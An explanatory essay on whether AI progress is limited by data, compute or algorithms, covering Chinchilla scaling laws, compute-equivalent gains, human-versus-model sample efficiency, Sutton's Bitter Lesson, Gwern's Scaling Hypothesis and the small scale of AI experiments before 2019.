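# Data, compute and algorithms as limits on AI progress, and the small scale of AI research before 2019

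## What does it mean for AI progress to be limited by data, compute or algorithms?

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems are neural networks, which are programs with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer sets by training the program on examples. Developers can improve such a system by using more computation in training (compute), supplying more or better examples (data), or finding a better method of learning (algorithms). Researchers disagree about which of the three limits progress.

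The amounts of data and compute used to train AI systems have grown enormously since the 1950s. The Perceptron Mark I, a neural network from 1957, learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right. According to *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), its training took six examples and about 700,000 operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 21 septillion operations (2.1 × 10^25). Algorithms have also changed, but they can't be counted in the same way. They include the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting its parameters and the procedure for a whole training run.

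Some people think AI progress is now limited by ideas. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. Others think progress is still limited by data and compute. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* even suggests that the mechanisms behind every recent breakthrough existed by the 1990s. People who hold this second view often argue that before about 2019, researchers worked at too small a scale to show the value of many good ideas.

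Whether these claims are right depends on how data, compute and algorithms combine. Researchers have a formula that describes part of this relationship for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

### Counting the inputs

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Our World in Data puts the average at four tokens for every three English words. It estimates that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was trained on about 4 billion tokens, and GPT-4 on almost 13 trillion. In pretraining, the first and general stage, the model predicts each next token in a large body of text, and training adjusts its parameters to make the correct token more probable. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, comes afterwards.

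The loss is the model's average error in these predictions, and lower is better. Researchers also call it log-perplexity, because raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among about seven equally likely tokens.

Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in single arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For pretraining a simple rule gives a good estimate:

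C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain the 6. To make a prediction, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, so four more. (The rule leaves out a part of the calculation that grows with the length of the text in view, which is small in large models.)

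So compute is tied to both model size and the amount of training text. More compute allows a developer to train a larger model, use more text, or do both, but a developer with a fixed amount of compute who doubles the parameters has to halve the tokens.

### The loss formula and its two floors

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. From the results Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, derived a scaling law, that is, a fitted formula which gives the loss as a function of the inputs:

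L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. Even a perfect reader of English cannot know what word comes next, and E measures that remaining uncertainty. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite number of parameters, since a small network cannot represent everything about text. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens. The exponents α and β set how fast these penalties shrink as N and D grow. The researchers chose the constants A, B, α, β and E to fit their training runs.

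They chose them slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fit described them poorly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed paper made matters worse. Their corrected version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule above gives a training compute of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for this model. The table shows the corrected formula's results for Chinchilla and some larger runs.

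| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.929 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.0815 | 0.0324 | 1.931 |
| 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.921 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.886 |
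| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | unlimited | 0 | 0.0752 | 1.892 |
| 70 billion | unlimited | unlimited | 0.0815 | 0 | 1.899 |

Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the loss from 1.974 to 1.929 but leaves the data penalty unchanged. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss cannot fall below 1.892, however large the model. Similarly, a model with 70 billion parameters cannot get below 1.899, however much text it is trained on. Increasing both parameters and training text tenfold lowers the loss to 1.886, below both limits. Using the same compute to increase parameters alone a hundredfold would lower it only to 1.909.

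*From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* calls a model data-limited when it has too few training tokens for its size, so that additional parameters go undertrained. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, is an example. It had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the loss formula gives a parameter penalty of 0.050 and a data penalty of 0.132. Doubling its tokens would have lowered the loss by 0.030, while doubling its parameters would have used the same amount of compute and lowered the loss by 0.011.

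But DeepMind had more text than it used to train Gopher. It used its compute to make the model larger rather than to train it on more text, which followed the scaling advice at the time. Chinchilla later did better with a similar amount of compute and a quarter of the parameters. D in the formula counts the tokens a model trains on, so a developer with unused text can increase D by using more compute. "Limited by data" means a shortage of data in the everyday sense only when useful text runs out.

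These numbers are not reliable to the third decimal place. Besiroglu and colleagues give B a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the formula on a large grid of training runs and found average errors of about 1.5 percent for models larger than those used to fit it, and 2 percent for larger amounts of data. On a loss of 1.9, that is an error of 0.03 or 0.04, nearly as much as the whole gain from ten times the parameters. The floors are the furthest extrapolation, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that predictions get worse the further one extrapolates in compute.

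Evidence conflicts on the formula's recommended split of compute between model size and training text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling (2025)* confirmed the recommendation after perturbing the original analysis in various ways, whereas Videau and colleagues find that the recommended ratio drifts far from theirs at the largest compute budgets. They replace the formula with one in which parameters and data interact, but it keeps the same general shape, in which each input sets a floor on the loss however much the other grows.

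### What a better algorithm changes

Algorithms enter the formula only through its constants. A method that gets more out of each parameter makes A smaller or α larger, and one that gets more out of each token makes B smaller or β larger. (Researchers call the amount that a learner gains from given data its sample efficiency.) Better text also changes the constants, which makes it hard to measure the effect of algorithms alone. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that their method cannot separate better algorithms from better data. An essay in the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI therefore calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", probably a misnomer. In practice, the term means the fall over time in the compute needed for a given performance, whatever the cause.

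On a graph with compute on the horizontal axis and the lowest loss achievable with that compute on the vertical axis, the curve slopes downwards. A better algorithm changes the curve. In the simplest case, the whole curve shifts to the left, so reaching any given loss takes, say, half as much compute as before, in small and large runs alike. Alternatively, the curve could become steeper, in which case the saving depends on the size of the run.

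The standard measure of the saving is the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it by comparing two models trained with the same compute C, one by the old method and one by the new. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is an estimate of the compute the old method would have needed to match the new model's performance. An innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2.

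Using the figures in the table above, suppose a new method reached a loss of 1.921 instead of 1.974 with Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The old method would need 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach the same loss, with the extra compute divided evenly between parameters and tokens. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is therefore 10, as if the developer had ten times as much compute. Researchers call the gain multiplied by the actual compute the effective compute.

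When the slope changes, the gain depends on the amount of compute. In a hypothetical example, two methods perform equally well at 10^16 FLOP, but the reducible part of the loss (the part in excess of E) falls as C^−0.10 under the old method and as C^−0.12 under the new one. The gain is then (C/10^16)^0.2, which is 1 (no improvement) at 10^16 FLOP, 2.5 at 10^18 and 10 at 10^21. At 10^14 FLOP it is 0.4, so a researcher who tested the new method at that size would find it worse than the old one and might well drop it.

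A method whose gain changes with compute in this way is a scale-dependent algorithm, and the historical argument depends on such methods existing. Because the gain varies with scale, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a function of compute and notes that a transformative method may look modest in small experiments.

The measure has weaknesses even when the slope doesn't change. A gain depends on the older method used for comparison, so a poor baseline makes the new method look better. It also depends on the task. Davidson and colleagues studied InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with extra training on human instructions and preferences. They estimated a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions but found none on many other language tests, so the 3,900 figure doesn't describe InstructGPT's gain over GPT-3 in general.

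### Three things that "limited by" can mean

The claim that compute limits AI may mean that growth in compute caused most of the improvement so far. It may also mean that compute is now the bottleneck, meaning that increasing it alone would speed progress more than increasing any other single input. A much stronger version is that progress would stop without more compute. Each of these three claims can be true while the others are false.

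A developer might train ever larger models by one method for ten years and then run out of text. All the progress up to then would have come from more compute and text, since the method never changed. Data would now be the bottleneck, but progress could continue, because a more sample-efficient method could learn more from the same text.

The bottleneck shifts in practice too. Willison (2024) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalling that around 2011 progress seemed to be limited by a lack of better ideas, and that he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times as large. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, he would have known exactly how to use one, and would then have asked for even more computing power. This is only one researcher's impression, but it shows why a claim about the bottleneck needs a date.

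Economists can state the claim about the present more exactly using elasticities. The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage by which the output changes when the input grows by one percent and all else stays the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds its models of AI progress from elasticities. In these models, whether an input can become a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are, meaning how much each needs the others. The paper gives the example of two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each uses half the compute, reducing one's use to zero only halves the total, and any further reduction has to come from the other.

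The claim that progress would stop requires extreme complementarity, meaning that no amount of one input can make up for a lack of another. The loss formula has this property for parameters and data, but only in the limit. Well before the loss nears its floor, adding more of either one still lowers it a little. Algorithms and compute can partly replace each other, as the idea of a compute-equivalent gain implies. Gundlach and colleagues stress how much algorithmic gains depend on growing compute, but they conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, not that they would end it.

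The two camps disagree about less than they seem to once these meanings are distinguished. Sutskever calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. His claim is about what would help most from now on, so evidence that compute drove past progress does not refute it. The historical argument is about a separate question, which is what would have worked earlier if researchers had had more compute and data.

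### Why "which input matters most" may have no answer

Suppose that over some period a laboratory's compute grows tenfold and its algorithms improve by a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Its effective compute has then grown a hundredfold. Without either one of these improvements, it would have grown only tenfold, leaving the laboratory with 90 percent less effective compute. The two losses add up to more than 100 percent because the inputs multiply, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the growth came from algorithms.

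One can instead count in factors of ten, which gives each input half the credit. This convention works as long as the gain from the new method is the same at every scale. It fails for the invented method above, because the split depends on which input changes first, even when the start and end points are the same. Suppose a laboratory moves from the old method at 10^16 FLOP to the new method at 10^21 FLOP, which is as good as the old method at 10^22. Effective compute has risen by six factors of ten. If the laboratory changes its method first, that change brings no gain, and compute gets credit for all six factors. If it buys the compute first, compute gets credit for five and the method for one.

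Ho and colleagues faced this difficulty with real data. Their model of progress is nonlinear, so they could not read each input's share from its coefficients. Instead, they used a technique from game theory that averages an input's contribution over the possible orders in which the inputs could be added. This is a reasonable way to estimate the shares, but the results depend partly on the rule for dividing credit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* gives a related warning that, because training inputs are complementary, one cannot extrapolate the gains from a single input over many orders of magnitude while the others stay fixed.

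Parameters and data also seem to reinforce each other. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues adds separate penalties for limited parameters and limited data, so extra parameters lower the loss by the same amount however much text there is. Videau and colleagues tested this and found that, across their data, extra parameters generally help more when there is also more text. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that hardware and algorithms complement each other in a similar way, since some methods are useful only on large computers.

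It is easier to say what limits progress at a given moment. In principle, one can determine what ten percent more compute or ten percent more text would bring, as with Gopher, but one has to specify what stays fixed. Laboratories use compute both for final training runs and for experiments to find and test new algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues count this experimental compute as a separate input. A laboratory that receives more chips may therefore end up with better algorithms, and a laboratory that seems short of ideas may be short of the compute to try them.

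## Why do some researchers say that algorithms are the limit, and what is the reply?

The argument that algorithms limit AI usually starts from the human brain. A child learns to talk, reason and pick up new skills from far fewer words than a language model reads, using a brain that runs on about 20 watts. So some way of learning from that little must exist, but today's AI systems learn much less from each word. People who think algorithms are the limit conclude that researchers have yet to find a better learning method, and that more chips and text are a poor substitute for it.

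### How much less data do people need?

Patel (2026) estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. The largest models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets 100,000 times as much data as a person, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as much. Even GPT-2 was trained on 4 billion tokens, twenty times what a person takes in while growing up.

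Other skills show a similar gap. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel reckons that even if one adds sixteen years of general experience of the physical world, the total is still at least a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the data Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars. (Hardware explains part of this. The network has to fit on the car's own computer, and a small network needs more data to reach a given performance.)

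These ratios compare the data behind two different results. A frontier model knows far more than any person, so its trillions of tokens don't measure how much data it needs to learn a single ability. In a related point, Sutskever said in his 2025 interview with Patel that a fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but understands what they know more deeply, and does not make the same mistakes.

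Comparing how much data people and models need to learn one more skill gives better evidence than the million-to-one figure, because both start with broad training. Patel points out that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. AI companies, however, pay hundreds of experts per skill to write example solutions and grading criteria. In reinforcement learning, a model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel gives no measured ratio, though, and models can learn some simple tasks from a few examples in a prompt.

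Larger models learn more from each token, but the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues suggests that size explains only part of why models need so much more text than people do. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and Patel puts frontier models at about 5 trillion parameters. Using the formula, he finds that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much text to reach the same loss. With the formula's corrected constants, an infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens to reach the loss of 1.974 that Chinchilla reached with 1.4 trillion. That is about a seventh as many tokens, but still more than 900 times what a person gets.

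The saving may be even smaller, because Videau and colleagues found that extra parameters generally help less when there is less text. But the formula describes one family of networks trained on each text once, so it cannot rule out savings from training on the same text more than once or from using a different kind of network. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

### Did evolution do part of the training?

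The usual objection is that a child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. A fair count of human training data might have to include that history.

Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He says it is 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome is actually closer to 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its 3 billion letters carries only two bits, and the smaller size strengthens his argument. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which are the goals the brain learns to meet. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has argued that the loss functions mattered more.

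The size of the genome limits how much evolution could pass on, but a few well-chosen starting assumptions can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. In a 2018 experiment, Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the usual visual cues in a simple video game, such as ladders that look like ladders. The time people needed to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. The experiment shows that fast human learning depends heavily on what the learner already knows, as well as on the learning method, though it does not separate inherited assumptions from those acquired in childhood.

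Sutskever accepts the evolutionary explanation for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for a very long time. He doubts that it explains language, and especially mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. People learn these reliably too, so he infers that they have a better general method of learning.

Another objection is that words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that sight, sound and the other senses bring the total to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. But people who are born blind or deaf miss much of this and are just as intelligent. Deaf people who sign and read also take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. So the volume of sights and sounds probably does not explain human intelligence, though everyone still has some senses and a body to explore with.

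### From Yudkowsky to Sutskever

The belief that AI is missing a key idea is older than language models. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI risk writer and researcher, debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a small team with the right insight might build a system that improved itself from unimpressive to superhuman within weeks or months, using very little compute. Hanson expected gradual progress from many contributors and cheaper hardware, with no single decisive insight.

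In 2023 people argued online about whether the rise of deep learning had vindicated Hanson or Yudkowsky. Hanson's defenders pointed to AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Its main components were all older, and it succeeded because graphics chips (GPUs) made a deeper network practical to train. Yudkowsky's side replied with a thought experiment. If someone had sent modern chips back to 2008, researchers might still have needed many years to reach GPT-3, because they would have had to think of the experiments, write the code and interpret the results. With the recipe for a small GPT model instead, they could have had one working within a year.

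A rough check of the claim about the recipe is to estimate how long GPT-J, the model its proponent suggested, would have taken to train in 2008. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and trained on about 400 billion tokens, which takes about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. IBM's Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, would have needed about four months at its theoretical top speed, which no training run achieves. Roadrunner could therefore barely have trained GPT-J, though a smaller model would have been much easier. Researchers also arrived at the recipe through years of experiments on later hardware, so it is not purely an idea.

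Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson foresaw what happened. Yudkowsky's scenario had no important role for giant computers, and Hanson admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a modern version of Yudkowsky's view. He thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he takes it to be a single general learning algorithm that starts from random settings. He argues that the genome is too small to specify anything very complicated, and that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people, with this one brain design, went on to invent farming, science and rockets. Since nobody knows how the cortex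 works, he concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered.

He also guesses that a human-level AI of this kind would need only about one consumer gaming GPU, even for training. Once the new method did anything impressive, he thinks between 0 and 30 person-years of research might be enough to reach superintelligence. These numbers depend on his opinions about which calculations the brain performs, and the cortex alone does not support them. By his own account, the theories of what its six layers do all contradict one another.

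Byrnes thinks such an algorithm could still be undiscovered, despite the money at stake, because simple ideas can stay hidden for a long time. His examples include wheels on suitcases, which could have come many years earlier, and causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. He expects language models to be no more than a handy tool in the search for a new method. But if AI systems can supply some of the missing ideas, compute can partly relieve the shortage.

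Sutskever's view is milder. He divides recent history into an age of research from roughly 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from roughly 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research after that. Companies learned from GPT-3 and the scaling laws that a larger version of the same recipe would reliably give better results, which made scaling a safer investment than paying researchers to look for something new. They all then scaled the same recipe, and he thinks there are now more companies than ideas.

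Sutskever considers the most fundamental problem to be that models generalise much worse than people. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career.

Sutskever does not think that finding new ideas takes the largest computers. AlexNet trained on two GPUs. The transformer, the network design behind almost all of today's language models, came out of experiments in 2017 that used at most 64 GPUs, equivalent to perhaps two current ones. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales. He asked how Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, would know which of fifty ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever answered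 that the company had raised $3 billion and had enough compute to convince itself and everyone else that an idea worked. He has a commercial interest in this being true, since his rivals have more compute. The transformer's history also doesn't fully answer Patel, because experiments on 64 GPUs could not show how well it would work at the size of GPT-3.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known reply to all this is Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), written before GPT-3. Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He thinks researchers tend to work as if they will always have the computers they have now. With a fixed amount of compute, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem,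 but this only helps at first. Meanwhile compute keeps getting cheaper, and before long a simpler method that can use more of it does better.

His examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. In Go, researchers also spent years trying to use human knowledge to reduce the search their programs needed. Go programs succeeded about twenty years after chess programs did, by combining large-scale search with learning from games they played against themselves.

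In speech recognition, some entrants in a US government competition in the 1970s used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants whose statistical methods used much more computation, and deep learning later used even more computation and less human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers first programmed computers to look for edges, simple solid shapes and other hand-designed features. Neural networks that learn features from images have replaced these methods.

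Sutton recounts these cases as history, without measurements. In each case the method and the hardware changed together, so the cases cannot show how much each contributed. A Go program from 1996 would almost certainly not have beaten the best players even on a computer from 2016, because it had no good way of learning from self-play.

Sutton's bitter lesson is advice about which algorithms to choose, though people often quote it as if algorithms did not matter. He recommends search and learning because they keep improving as compute grows, and he wants researchers to build in only general methods of discovery. A learning method as good as the brain's would fit this advice. In February 2026 Econlib published an essay arguing that AI now needs algorithmic cleverness as well as scale, because energy and data are limited. A reader, Brent Buckner, correctly commented that a call for better learning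 algorithms does not refute Sutton.

Sutton, whom people often cite in favour of scaling, has become a critic of language models and thinks that the industry is scaling the wrong method. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he granted that language models use enormous compute, but said that they also depend on huge amounts of human knowledge in the form of text and do not learn from the results of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson.

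### The Scaling Hypothesis

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, made a bolder claim than Sutton's. Branwen was responding to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 used an old design and was trained only to predict the next token. Given a few examples in its prompt, it could still do arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams, though nobody had designed it to learn this way. The scaling curves showed no sign of flattening.

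The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Branwen explains why by describing what a model learns during training. It first learns how often each letter occurs, then words, then grammar. Most of its remaining errors are in places where good prediction takes knowledge or reasoning, such as whether ice cream in a freezer will melt or freeze. A small network with little data can rely on memorised examples. But a large body of text contains too many sums to memorise, so at some point it becomes easier for the network to learn addition.

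If this is right, small differences in loss can hide large differences in ability. Branwen estimates that always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, lowers a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A person predicting English text has an average loss of about 0.7 bits per character, and Branwen expects the last few hundredths of a bit before a model reaches that level to require the most intelligence.

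Branwen contrasts this with a weak form of the hypothesis, which he attributes to DeepMind. On the weak view, researchers still have to find the right algorithms, roughly one brain function at a time, and then scale each one up. Compute matters mainly because it helps them search. Branwen was once sceptical about scaling, but by 2020 he thought that events supported the strong view: "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come".

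The essay's forecast was largely right. Branwen suggested that developers might build far larger models that handled images and video as well as text and used reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, and this is roughly what they did. But the outcome does not establish the strong form. Developers also added new stages of training, first on human preferences and later on problems with checkable answers, so today's models are more than enlarged copies of GPT-3. The strong form also assumes that a scalable design is available, when researchers have to invent one first.

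Sutskever favored scaling at the time. Branwen quotes him as saying that the ideas had all been there, but that the field had lacked data, compute and the conviction that those ideas would work. Sutskever's earlier interview with Patel, from his time at OpenAI, has a chapter titled "New ideas are overrated". He has not necessarily contradicted himself, since he believes the bottleneck has moved.

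### Does the brain show what limits progress today?

The brain is good evidence that better learning algorithms are possible, but much weaker evidence that the lack of them is the bottleneck, because the brain learned just as efficiently in 1990. Sutskever says that some researchers in the 1990s had pretty good ideas but could give only tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody, so the bottleneck was compute. Someone reasoning from the brain alone would have concluded that the bottleneck was ideas. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain to argue for the importance of compute. Decades ago, he compared the power of brains and computers and predicted that affordable machines would not be fast enough for intelligence even somewhat below the human level until the 2020s.

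Learning the way the brain does may also take a lot of compute. One rough estimate puts a brain's computation over a human lifetime at 3 × 10^23 operations, about half of Chinchilla's training compute. Spread over 200 million tokens, that is more than 10^15 operations per token, thousands of times as many as Chinchilla used. Most of this computation goes to seeing, moving and other things besides language, and estimates of the total differ by factors of a thousand or more. Still, people may need so little data partly because their brains do so much computation on each piece. Sutskever allows for this possibility, and says that things would be harder if neurons compute more than we think. In that case, a brain-like algorithm might exist but need a very large computer. Byrnes's guess that a single gaming GPU would be enough can be right only if the brain does much less computation than this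 estimate.

Poor sample efficiency also matters less where data is plentiful. As Patel points out, nobody would employ a person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a programmer. But an AI company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of uses. He expects the inefficiency to matter more in jobs that often involve unfamiliar problems, including software engineering. He also thinks recent progress came mainly from more and better data, and doubts that models have learned to get much more out of each token. If he is right, AI has advanced a long way without the algorithm that the brain comparison suggests is missing.

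Even if scaling stops short of human-level AI, researchers may not take long to find the new idea they need. Scott Alexander argues this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), using a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. If the last comparable advance came *s* years ago, the rule gives a probability of *t*/(*s* + *t*) that the next will come within *t* years. The transformer appeared nine years before the essay, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent after about five years.

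A rule that uses a single date deserves little weight. Alexander's remark about incentives is more useful, because he expects laboratories to avoid the risk of a new approach for as long as scaling keeps working, and to try the many existing proposals as soon as it stops. That fits Sutskever's complaint that scaling crowded out everything else, and suggests that new ideas are scarce partly because the old ones still work so well.

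## How small were AI experiments before 2019, and why?

Sutskever was right that the demonstrations of the 1990s were tiny. LeNet-5, one of the best-known neural networks of that decade, learned to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 small images. Training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took more than 300 trillion times as much compute as training LeNet-5.

The table compares seven landmark systems. The compute figures come from Epoch AI's database, which began with the 123 systems that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected for *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*. GPT-6 Astra has the highest compute estimate in the database, according to Our World in Data, but about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest.

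| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the row above | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron Mark I | 1957 | 6.9 × 10^5 | – | 6 examples |
| Zip code network | 1989 | 1.5 × 10^12 | 2.2 million | 7,291 images |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | 2.8 × 10^12 | 1.9 | 60,000 images |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 170,000 | 1.2 million images |
| Transformer | 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 16 | up to 36 million sentence pairs |
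| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 260 | about 4 billion tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 490,000 | tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (Patel's estimate for the largest models) |

Researchers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories designed the 1989 system to read zip codes on US mail. It was an early convolutional network, a type of neural network that checks for the same small visual patterns at every position in an image. LeNet-5 was a successor. AlexNet sorted photographs into a thousand categories, and the first transformer translated English into German and French.

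These figures are rough. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives a margin of error of a factor of 3 either way for the best-documented estimates and about 31 for the most speculative, so the ratio of 1.9 between the two digit-reading networks is too small to mean much. The first ratio depends on the choice of perceptron, since another one from 1960 used about a thousand times as much compute as the 1957 machine. GPT-2's figure corresponds to about fifty passes through 4 billion tokens. By the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, a single pass with 1.5 billion parameters takes only 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP.

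Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used to train milestone systems doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010, close to the pace at which chips improved. After 2010 it doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. Growth has continued at about that rate, and Our World in Data puts it at roughly 4.3-fold a year from 2010 to 2026. Training datasets have grown more slowly, doubling every nine to ten months since 2010, according to Our World in Data.

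### The standard datasets

For years, researchers in each subfield trained and tested their systems on the same few datasets so that they could compare results. MNIST, the dataset used to train LeNet-5, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a greyscale image of a single digit, 28 by 28 pixels in size.

Language researchers used the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989. The standard version for language models has a vocabulary of 10,000, with one placeholder for all rarer words. Its training text is about 930,000 words long, roughly a millionth the length of Chinchilla's. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in 930,000 words in about a month.

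ImageNet was much larger than either. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues recruited about 49,000 online workers to label millions of pictures, as the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2026) recounts in *AI's Scale*. The annual competition that AlexNet won used about 1.2 million of them for training, and most researchers kept using that number afterwards. In 2017 Chen Sun and colleagues at Google noted that the largest standard image dataset had not grown in five years, although networks had grown and chips had become more powerful. They trained on 300 million of Google's own images and found that performance still rose with the logarithm of the number of images.

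Huge collections of text existed too. In 2007 Google built a language model for translation from about 2 trillion tokens of web text, more than Chinchilla used fifteen years later. The model only counted how often short sequences of words occurred. According to Epoch AI, training it took 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP on 1,500 processors. Even a small neural network, with 10 million parameters, would have needed more than 80 times as much compute to train on that text once.

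### What could one machine do?

An academic experiment usually ran on one machine. MacKenzie writes that a typical research project of 2012 to 2014 used no more than about eight graphics chips, and many used fewer. According to Epoch AI, the University of Freiburg's U-Net, a 2015 network that outlines cells in microscope images, used one chip and 5.1 × 10^16 FLOP. Oxford's 2014 image classifier, VGG16, used four chips and more than two hundred times as much compute. Even some landmark work at companies ran on one machine. The first transformer and OpenAI's 2018 model GPT-1 each trained on eight chips.

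AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics chips in the bedroom of Alex Krizhevsky, one of its designers. At that speed, training GPT-2 would have taken about 60 years, though the model would not have fit in the chips' memory.

Large companies could run far larger experiments. Google's 2016 translation system used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, over three times as much as GPT-2. The version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year used about as much as GPT-2. Google also used 800 chips and slightly more compute than GPT-2 to search for better network designs, which it tested on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images. So at least one company had enough hardware to train GPT-2 by 2016, but used it for other things.

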